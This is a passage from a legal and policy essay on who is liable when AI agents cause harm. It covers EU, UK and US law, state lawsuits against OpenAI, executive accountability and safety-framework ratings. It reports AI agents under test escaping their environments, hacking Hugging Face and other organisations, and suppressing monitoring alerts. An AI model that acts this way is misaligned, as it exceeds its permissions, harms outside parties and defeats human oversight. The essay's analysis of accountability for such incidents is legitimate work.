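The directive is poorly suited to the incidents of 2026, when AI models under test got into the systems of real organisations. Under Article 5, only natural persons can claim for their own damage, so a company could not claim the cost of rebuilding its servers. Even if it could, the directive does not cover property or data used only for work. The directive also applies only to products placed on the market or put into service, and Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer that proves it did neither.

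The exemption may be narrower than it looks. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and "putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. If a laboratory's employees in Dublin use an unreleased model for their daily work, a victim could argue that the laboratory has put it into service. It is less clear whether a test counts as "use", and a test on servers in California would probably fall outside the definition.

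| What happened | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A released agent cancels a passenger's flight and she buys another | No, because she has lost only money |
| A released agent deletes a customer's wedding photographs | Yes, from the software firm and perhaps the laboratory |
| A released agent wipes a hotel's booking system | No, because the hotel is a company and the data are for business |
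| An unreleased model breaks into a website and deletes a private person's photographs | Probably not, unless the developer had already put the model to commercial use in the EU |

The last row is the hardest to justify. The person who lost her photographs never chose to deal with the laboratory, which alone decided whether, where and how to run the test. She can still sue for negligence under national law, but without the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions, she would have to show what the laboratory did wrong inside a private testing environment.

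### The AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it

The European Commission once planned to help people in her position. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive to go with the new product rules. The directive would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's breach of a duty of care had caused what its AI system did. It would not have created strict liability, so the claimant would still have had to prove the breach, and that what the system did had caused her loss. Businesses as well as individuals could have used these rules.

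The Commission withdrew its proposed directive in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The 2026 incidents reopened the argument. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody praises an exploding phone charger for being innovative, and called for a liability act that covers testing and development.

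Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amendments that delayed parts of the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had repeatedly taken the same view at a summit in Dublin the week before.

The AI Act gives the Commission powers over testing that it can use now. The Commission has asked several developers how they comply and is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions. But a fine under the Act goes to the public purse and does not pay for repairs. Kokalari's better argument is that another law would burden European firms, most of which deploy other companies' models. A law limited to the testing of very capable models would avoid most of that burden, because few companies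 do such testing and those that do can afford insurance.

The parties are less neatly divided than the debate suggested. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Jahangir that the members who see gaps in the law include Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's own centre-right group. Voss has also criticised the Commission for enforcing the AI Act too weakly. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, the firm most obviously exposed to liability, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

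Bringing back the 2022 text would help less than its supporters suggest. If a test model had entered a company's systems, the company could have obtained evidence more easily and relied on the presumption, but it would still have had to show carelessness. Van Sparrentak's idea goes further because it would be written with testing in mind. Strict liability suits testing better than it suits refund agents because the developer controls the whole activity, receives all of the commercial benefit, and is a stranger to the people it may harm, who can do little to protect themselves. In Shavell's terms, strict liability would make the developer consider both how many dangerous tests to run and how carefully to run each one.

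### The United Kingdom's review

The United Kingdom left the EU before the new directive, so its law still follows the 1985 model. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity. It covers a faulty program in a car's brakes as part of the car, but it is doubtful whether it covers downloaded or web-based software. Courts also assess a product's safety as of the time the producer supplied it, which suits products that stay the same better than an AI agent that changes every month.

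The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, has been reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and consulting on whether it should cover software and AI. In a separate discussion paper of July 2025, *AI and the Law*, the Commission asked whether autonomous systems could cause harm for which nobody is liable. It mentioned the radical option of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that victims could sue them.

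Making an AI system itself liable would work only if the system had money. Otherwise, a company could put each risky agent into a legal shell with an empty bank account, as a shipowner might put each ship into a separate company. Requiring every such agent to carry insurance might get victims paid, but it would be simpler to require the firm that runs the agent to carry it. Neither the review nor the paper changes the law. For now, a British customer who loses files to a faulty agent would usually have to rely on her contract, consumer rights over digital content, or proof of negligence.

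### What American courts have decided

The United States has no national liability law for AI, so courts apply older rules. Most of the important rulings so far are preliminary. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would then give the claimant a remedy.

*Product liability.* In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's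 output was protected speech. Google stayed in the case partly because it could be liable as the maker of a component.

The distinction between design and ideas is useful but hard to apply, because a language model's design consists largely of what it tends to say. A missing age check is clearly a design issue, but a chatbot's tendency to profess love to teenagers could be either. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no higher court reviewed the ruling. Other American judges can follow its reasoning but don't have to.

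Product liability would not help the refund agent's passengers in America either, because courts there generally leave purely financial losses in such cases to contract law.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a company that supplied hiring software to employers. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, said that companies using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, once less than an hour after he applied at night. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable under anti-discrimination law as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that they had delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. The judge distinguished this from software that only applies an employer's own criteria.

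Workday, the company, was the "agent" in the legal sense, and its software was only the means by which it did the job. The ruling matters to system builders because it gives victims a way to sue the supplier without removing the employer's own liability. In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age discrimination claim. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated.

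This reasoning fits well with the idea that responsibility should follow control. If a supplier decides who gets rejected and the employer never looks at the rejected applications, the employer has handed that decision to the supplier. The reasoning would extend less easily to the laboratory whose model the supplier uses, because no employer delegated anything to the laboratory.

In the best-known ruling on a company's own chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages because its chatbot had misinformed him. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's actual policy, which another page of its website explained, did not allow that. Air Canada suggested that the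 chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and the award was small, but it is the closest real case to the travel company's. Moffatt did not have to find out which firm had built the chatbot or why it was wrong, because his contract was with the airline, and the airline had chosen to use a chatbot to answer him on its behalf.

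### California bars the autonomy defence

California has barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. The law covers the whole supply chain, so in the refund case the laboratory, the software firm and the travel company could not argue that nobody decided to cancel the flights.

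AB 316 does not create liability. The claimant still needs a legal basis for her claim, such as negligence, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or blame another firm. The argument about foresight can come close to the barred defence. A developer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent did it, but it can argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do it, which is more persuasive the more unpredictable the agent is.

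Negligence law generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. The software firm could foresee that an agent with the power to cancel bookings might cancel the wrong ones, so the firm need not have predicted the misunderstanding about refunds. A company that gives an agent broad powers and tests it on attacking computers can likewise foresee an unwanted attack.

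A company that suffers such an attack might also struggle to recover its losses through a negligence claim in California. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court decided that businesses near a huge natural gas leak could not recover lost income this way, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The same reasoning might block a claim by a hacked company that lost customers and paid investigators. Its claim would be stronger if the intruder had altered or destroyed its systems. Computer crime laws also give victims a separate right to sue, but they often require that the defendant acted intentionally or without authority. AB 316 does not settle whose intention counts when an agent breaks in without being told to.

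### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first suit by a state specifically over alleged cyberattacks by the company's agents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Other governments had already sued over ChatGPT. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Florida's earlier suit also names Altman, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the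 public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. These earlier suits concern a product already available to the public, while California's main complaint is about what OpenAI did with models it was still developing.

California's suit against OpenAI followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Bonta opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed defendants, whom the state can identify later. California has not yet proved any of its allegations.

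One of California's claims is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. That wording seems meant to counter the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which AB 316 still allows.

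The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers conduct harming a community or a considerable number of people, such as blocking roads or polluting the air. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that any benefit to society from unsafe testing does not justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online.

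California has used nuisance law against dangerous products before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld an order that three companies pay to deal with lead paint in people's homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was harmful. The order California wants against OpenAI would be easier to carry out, because OpenAI has full control over its tests, whereas the paint companies no longer had any control over the paint. Showing harm to the public at large will be harder. Lead paint was in a great many homes, but OpenAI's agents entered a limited number of systems, and the state relies heavily on what the agents might do next.

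California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. According to the complaint, as described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. If both figures are right, more than 50 incidents were unknown to the public.

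A loss of control is not necessarily a cyberattack. In some of the 80 incidents, an agent may only have reached a website it should not have, for a few seconds. Bonta blurs this distinction a little by calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But according to Mint, OpenAI promised in its September disclosure framework to err on the side of transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. A large number of minor incidents would therefore not fully explain the difference, unless OpenAI had not finished reviewing them. California says it cannot tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders.

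The state also cites incidents involving the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and OpenAI's own infrastructure. The most useful example for a court may be a smaller incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, when an agent left its environment during a training run. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours because people had to stop it manually. If that is true, OpenAI knew about the problem and could have stopped the run, but lacked a procedure for doing so promptly.

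California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, which in effect means making its testing safe. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But the court could also count misleading statements to customers. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under consumer protection laws for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high because the trial judge had counted a large number of individual marketing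 communications. OpenAI has far more customers than the implants had, though the state would have to connect the violations to particular statements about safety.

None of this would compensate Hugging Face. KPBS reports that California wants "monetary damages", but the complaint's title lists penalties and orders, not damages. Penalties go to public funds, and OpenAI might have to return what it gained, not what its victims lost. Hugging Face would need to bring its own claim and would face the same difficulties as other hacked companies. California's suit is better understood as a way to enforce the duty to prevent harm. A court order about how OpenAI tests its next model could matter more than the penalties, but a judge would have to decide what safe testing involves, which OpenAI and its evaluators are still working out.

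OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said that OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office, which contradicts the state's account of the subpoenas.

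OpenAI is right that it is not alone, since models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered real organisations' systems. But a common fault is not a defence by itself. In 1932 Learned Hand ruled on two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a precaution that is plainly worth having. OpenAI would do better to argue that its precautions were reasonable given what anyone knew in July, but the state will point to OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back almost a decade.

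OpenAI has a stronger argument about disclosure, which its public reply leaves out. Much of California's case comes from the company's own reports. Bonta cites its October announcement that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research paper published a month later on how more capable models are harder to supervise. Other laboratories will notice that the company that published the most about its failures is the one in court, and they may disclose less. Courts could reduce this risk by lowering penalties for incidents that a company disclosed promptly and fully, and reserving the highest penalties for those it kept to itself. This would help OpenAI with the 27 incidents it reported, but it would expose the company to the highest penalties for the rest.

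## Are the people who run AI companies personally responsible?

California sued OpenAI's corporate entities. Florida sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to hold him personally liable. If responsibility follows control, it should extend to the people who make a company's decisions. But most employees decide very little, and victims usually sue the company, which has more money than its staff.

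### What leaders control

An engineer at an AI company can improve a safety test but cannot decide how many weeks of testing a model gets. Chief executives, who are often founders, set budgets and release dates and decide whether to train a larger model. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Major funders set the terms on which the company gets money for its next model.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) gives examples of all these powers, though they are allegations, many taken from press reports, that Florida has not yet proved. According to the complaint, Altman promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the risk that an AI system might appear helpful and then turn against people, but the team received only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest and worst chips. If so, the researchers could not have made up the shortfall by taking more care.

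The complaint also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a rival release from Google, which cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. If so, the staff knew about the risks but had no authority to delay the launch. Altman would have had that authority and could have learned about the risks by listening to them, so he, unlike the staff, would have had control in the full sense.

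Directors may have less control than their legal powers suggest. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been candid with it. Microsoft then hired him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow. Four days after his dismissal he returned as chief executive, with a new board. Although no single employee could have delayed a launch, together they reversed the board's decision, and they could presumably have used the same threat to demand more testing.

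Funders can have a similar influence. Florida says that half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits. That condition was not about safety, but a funder that can change how a company distributes its profits could also insist on an outside safety review, unlike a teacher who owns a tiny stake through her pension fund.

### The duty of oversight in American company law

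OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee a company. They are liable only if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or set one up and then knowingly ignored it. Carelessness is not enough, and most company charters waive directors' liability for it, but a charter cannot waive liability for bad faith.

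Three cases show where courts have drawn the line.

| Company | What shareholders alleged about the board | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell, ice cream (2019) | It had no committee or regular discussion on food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people | The case went ahead |
| Boeing, aircraft (2021) | It had no committee or regular reports on aircraft safety before two crashes killed 346 people | The case went ahead, and insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it |
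| SolarWinds, software (2022) | It heard nothing about cybersecurity for about two years before hackers used its software to reach its customers | The judge dismissed the case |

The SolarWinds board had at least assigned cybersecurity to committees, and the judge found poor oversight but no bad faith. He also noted that the company had not broken any law. Delaware courts are much more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring the law than for misjudging a business risk. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a board that never asked whether its company was doing so would look more like Blue Bell's than SolarWinds'.

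The duty does little for people outside the company. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so Boeing's settlement went to Boeing, while the families of the dead had to bring their own claims. The shareholders of a private AI company are mostly investors and employees, who may want it to move faster. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a further condition that directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security. That gives the state some basis for stepping in when shareholders don't.

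Executives have a duty of oversight too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must watch for serious problems in the areas they run. A head of research could therefore be liable for ignoring repeated reports that agents were leaving their test environments, even if those reports never reached the board.

### Florida's case against Altman

Outsiders can sue an executive directly, but he is generally liable only if he took part in the wrongdoing. That is why the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, and chose which features went into production.

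It also alleges that he misled people who might have stopped him. In December 2022, he told the board that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, but the panel had not approved all of them. In 2023, he told OpenAI's president that, on legal advice, a new model did not need a safety review. When asked, the company's general counsel was "confused where sam got that impression". If Florida can prove this, Altman could not easily argue that he had relied on the company's own checks.

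Florida accuses Altman and OpenAI of unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance. It accuses only OpenAI of fraud. The state is seeking damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, where "wilful" includes violations that a defendant should have known about.

Causation will probably be the hardest thing for Florida to prove. The complaint says several people who died, killed others or became deluded had been using GPT-4o, but the state still has to show that more testing would have revealed the relevant fault and that OpenAI would have fixed it. OpenAI denies responsibility for the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which prompted the state's investigation. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that the company describes ChatGPT as a general-purpose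 tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes.

So far the main ruling has been about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July 2026, arguing that one count depended on a federal law about children's privacy. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the judge disagreed in September and sent the case back to state court. The ruling did not address whether Altman is responsible.

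Florida's courts may never decide whether Sam Altman is personally responsible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, he has reserved the argument that they have no jurisdiction over him because he lives in California. A 1993 Florida Supreme Court decision, *Doe v. Thompson*, supports that argument. A woman attacked while working at a Florida convenience store sued the chief executive of the company that owned the chain, and the court held that decisions he made for the company from another state did not give Florida's courts jurisdiction over him. The court made an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, so much may depend on the allegations that Altman approved deceptive conduct. Leaving him out of the fraud count could weaken the state's position.

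On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. The request covers its chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company (Bolado, 2026, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Naming him would add little while he runs OpenAI, because an order against a company generally binds officers who know about it, but it would matter if he left and started another AI company. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the order only as a request.

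### What senators have proposed

Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a duty of care for AI developers. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators were also considering letting the government ask federal courts to block unsafe models, and stopping states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. The proposal concerned companies. Reuters, which wrote the report, could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

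Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to the developers and operators of AI agents. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either kind of violation.

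Acting recklessly normally means ignoring a known risk, and courts have no settled way to apply that to software. Hawley's own explanation, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is clearer. He says companies should be liable when they design agents recklessly, and users when they deploy them recklessly.

Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". The provisions MeriTalk describes apply to developers and operators, and a company cannot go to prison. Unless the bill has a separate rule for executives, prosecutors would have to show that a particular person committed or helped commit the offence. That could be hard in a large company, where the person who knew what the agent could do may not be the one who refused to pay for the safeguard.

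American food and drug law deals with this problem more directly. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had got into a warehouse. He had not caused the problem himself, but he had the authority to prevent or correct it and had failed to do so. He was fined $250. Under the same rule, two executives of an egg company were later sentenced to three months in prison each after their eggs spread salmonella. The rule ties liability closely to control, so it excuses an executive who was powerless to prevent the violation. Congress could adopt it for the testing of dangerous models, where a chief executive can nearly always order a pause, but it would be too harsh for every mistake by a released agent.

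### Naming the person in charge

A court can assign responsibility more fairly if the company has already done so. Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four functions.

| Function | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee |
| Ownership | Managing the risks from particular models | The head of research or of product |
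| Support and monitoring | Advising the owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board independently whether the process works | An internal audit chief, or outside assessors |

Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. If Florida's account of the 20% promise is right, OpenAI's team had a clear task but lacked the resources, and this part of the Commitment would have applied. Separating functions matters just as much, because an auditor who reports directly to the board can correct a chief executive whose mistakes the board could not easily detect if it heard about safety only from him.

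Safety frameworks also assign roles. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* created a Responsible Scaling Officer, and under the 2024 version the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether safeguards were good enough. A named officer helps, provided she can say no. If the chief executive can overrule her in private, she may be blamed for decisions that were his. The policy would protect her better if it required the company to record each disagreement and send it to the board.

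On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit report that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It may still have indirect legal effects. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on safety promises that the company allegedly broke, and a state could make the same argument against a company that advertised its board committee but gave it no work. Directors would also find it harder to claim that nobody had told them safety was their job.

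### Britain's senior managers

The United Kingdom has tried a stricter version of this approach in finance. After the 2008 crash, regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because decisions had passed through so many committees that no individual seemed responsible for them. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, a bank needs a regulator's approval to appoint someone to a top post. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager in charge of that area, but must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the requirement before it took effect.

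The case of Carlos Abarca shows how this might work for AI. He was chief information officer of TSB when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Another company had built the system, but in 2023 the regulator fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not made sure that this supplier was ready. Likewise, if an AI company had a senior manager responsible for outside testing, and a test environment turned out to be connected to the internet, she could not simply blame the testing firm. She would have to show what she had asked the firm and what evidence she had seen.

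British financial firms are not allowed to pay such fines for their managers or insure them against the cost. Delaware lets companies cover many of the costs of executives who acted in good faith and buy insurance for the rest, so personal liability in America can cost an executive very little.

The regime would be hard to copy without a regulator that licenses AI companies. Approval has force in banking because a bank cannot operate without permission. Some managers may also spend more time documenting their decisions than improving them. But even without licensing, a law could require each large developer to file a responsibilities map. With such a map, California's investigators would have known whom to ask why a training run continued for two hours after an alarm.

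### Staff who report dangers

In 2018 UK regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the whistleblower behind an anonymous letter about a colleague Staley had hired. It was their best-known early case against a senior manager. Leaders can control what the board and the public learn, so making them responsible works badly if employees are afraid to contradict them.

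Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about these terms, and OpenAI withdrew them. The next month, current and former employees of several laboratories published an open letter saying that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

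California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. The quarterly reports strengthen the duty of oversight, because directors who read a warning and do nothing come close to the conduct that *Stone v. Ritter* condemned.

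The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer who maintains the test servers may be the first to notice that one can reach the internet, but would have to rely on general employment law, which mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Signatories of the Code also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

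Legal protection for employees who raise concerns can't make a company act on them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Florida's lawyers quoted him in their request for an order. An employee with evidence of a specific danger could do more by taking it to a regulator, but someone who objects to a company's whole strategy has no obvious office to go to.

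### If rivals would carry on

Leaders often reply that they do not control the race. They argue that if one company stopped training larger models, its rivals would continue, customers and researchers would move to them, and the world would be no safer. It might be worse off if the company that stopped was the most careful.

Suppose five AI companies of equal size each have a 2% chance per year of a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 9.6%. If one company closes and its customers divide evenly among the rest, each rival has a quarter more business and perhaps a 2.5% chance of an accident, so the overall chance is still about 9.6%. If the company instead stays open and halves its own risk, the overall chance falls to about 8.7%. Even if it lost half its customers because of its precautions, the overall chance would be about 9.2%. The argument that rivals would take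 over a closed company's business may therefore excuse a leader for keeping the company open, but not for neglecting precautions such as properly sealing test environments.

The example assumes separate accidents, but some leaders fear a single catastrophe caused by whoever first builds a system that people cannot control. In that case, keeping a careful company in front could matter a great deal. But every leader can believe that their own company is the careful one, and trying to stay in front can make it less careful. OpenAI, for example, allegedly cut GPT-4o's testing to beat Google by a day.

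The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job in a laboratory that makes chemical weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought that this could not settle whether George should accept, because it leaves out his special responsibility for what he himself does. Someone who cares only about outcomes will be less persuaded, but even on that view George has no reason to take the job unless he would do it less zealously than his replacement.

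Leaders also have more freedom to stop than the argument suggests. Florida's lawyers wrote that OpenAI claimed it could not stop unless the government forced it to. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that, three days before Florida's filing, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Nobody had forced it to, so the decision belonged to OpenAI's leaders, although a short pause after an embarrassing incident is much easier than a long one that lets rivals overtake.

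The people who run AI companies can also act together. Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate, and Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. An agreement among rivals could remove most of the disadvantage of slowing down, because no company would lose its place. But it might be illegal, because American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer, and safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defense that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

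Some AI executives have therefore supported an exemption from competition law. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley opposed the exemption and any role for the companies in writing the rules. He has good reason to worry that an agreement to slow down could also keep prices high and new companies out. But if Congress refuses to let companies coordinate, it has more reason to impose a common limit itself, because otherwise it would be blaming their leaders for a race it had barred them from agreeing to end.

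Florida's request would not solve this problem, because it would bind only one company. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, said that Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down. According to Hindustan Times, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was committed to working with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry". That is a fair objection to the order Florida wants. It is also a reason for Altman to lobby Congress for an industry-wide law, since few people are better placed to persuade Congress and he does not need his rivals' agreement to try.

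## Do these duties prevent harm in practice?

If the travel company starts to require staff approval for cancellations and a year passes without another bad weekend, the approvals may have prevented one, or the agent may have made no serious mistakes that year. The company can't tell which, because it has no identical year without approvals to compare. Researchers who study AI companies have the same difficulty. They can read what a company has promised and count the accidents that journalists report, but they can't count the accidents that were prevented. Most of the evidence so far therefore concerns what companies wrote down.

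### Grades for safety frameworks

The most detailed ratings of frontier safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

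Those scores are low partly because nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the gap is therefore not due to the difficulty of the science. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, which banks have long had. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they were willing to accept. If a company's framework commits it only to avoiding "severe" risks, nobody can later show that the company accepted too much risk.

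Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks and did not assess their conduct. A company with careful engineers but a vague framework would score badly, and one that copied the best paragraphs from a rival's framework would score well.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers conduct. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered.

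| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
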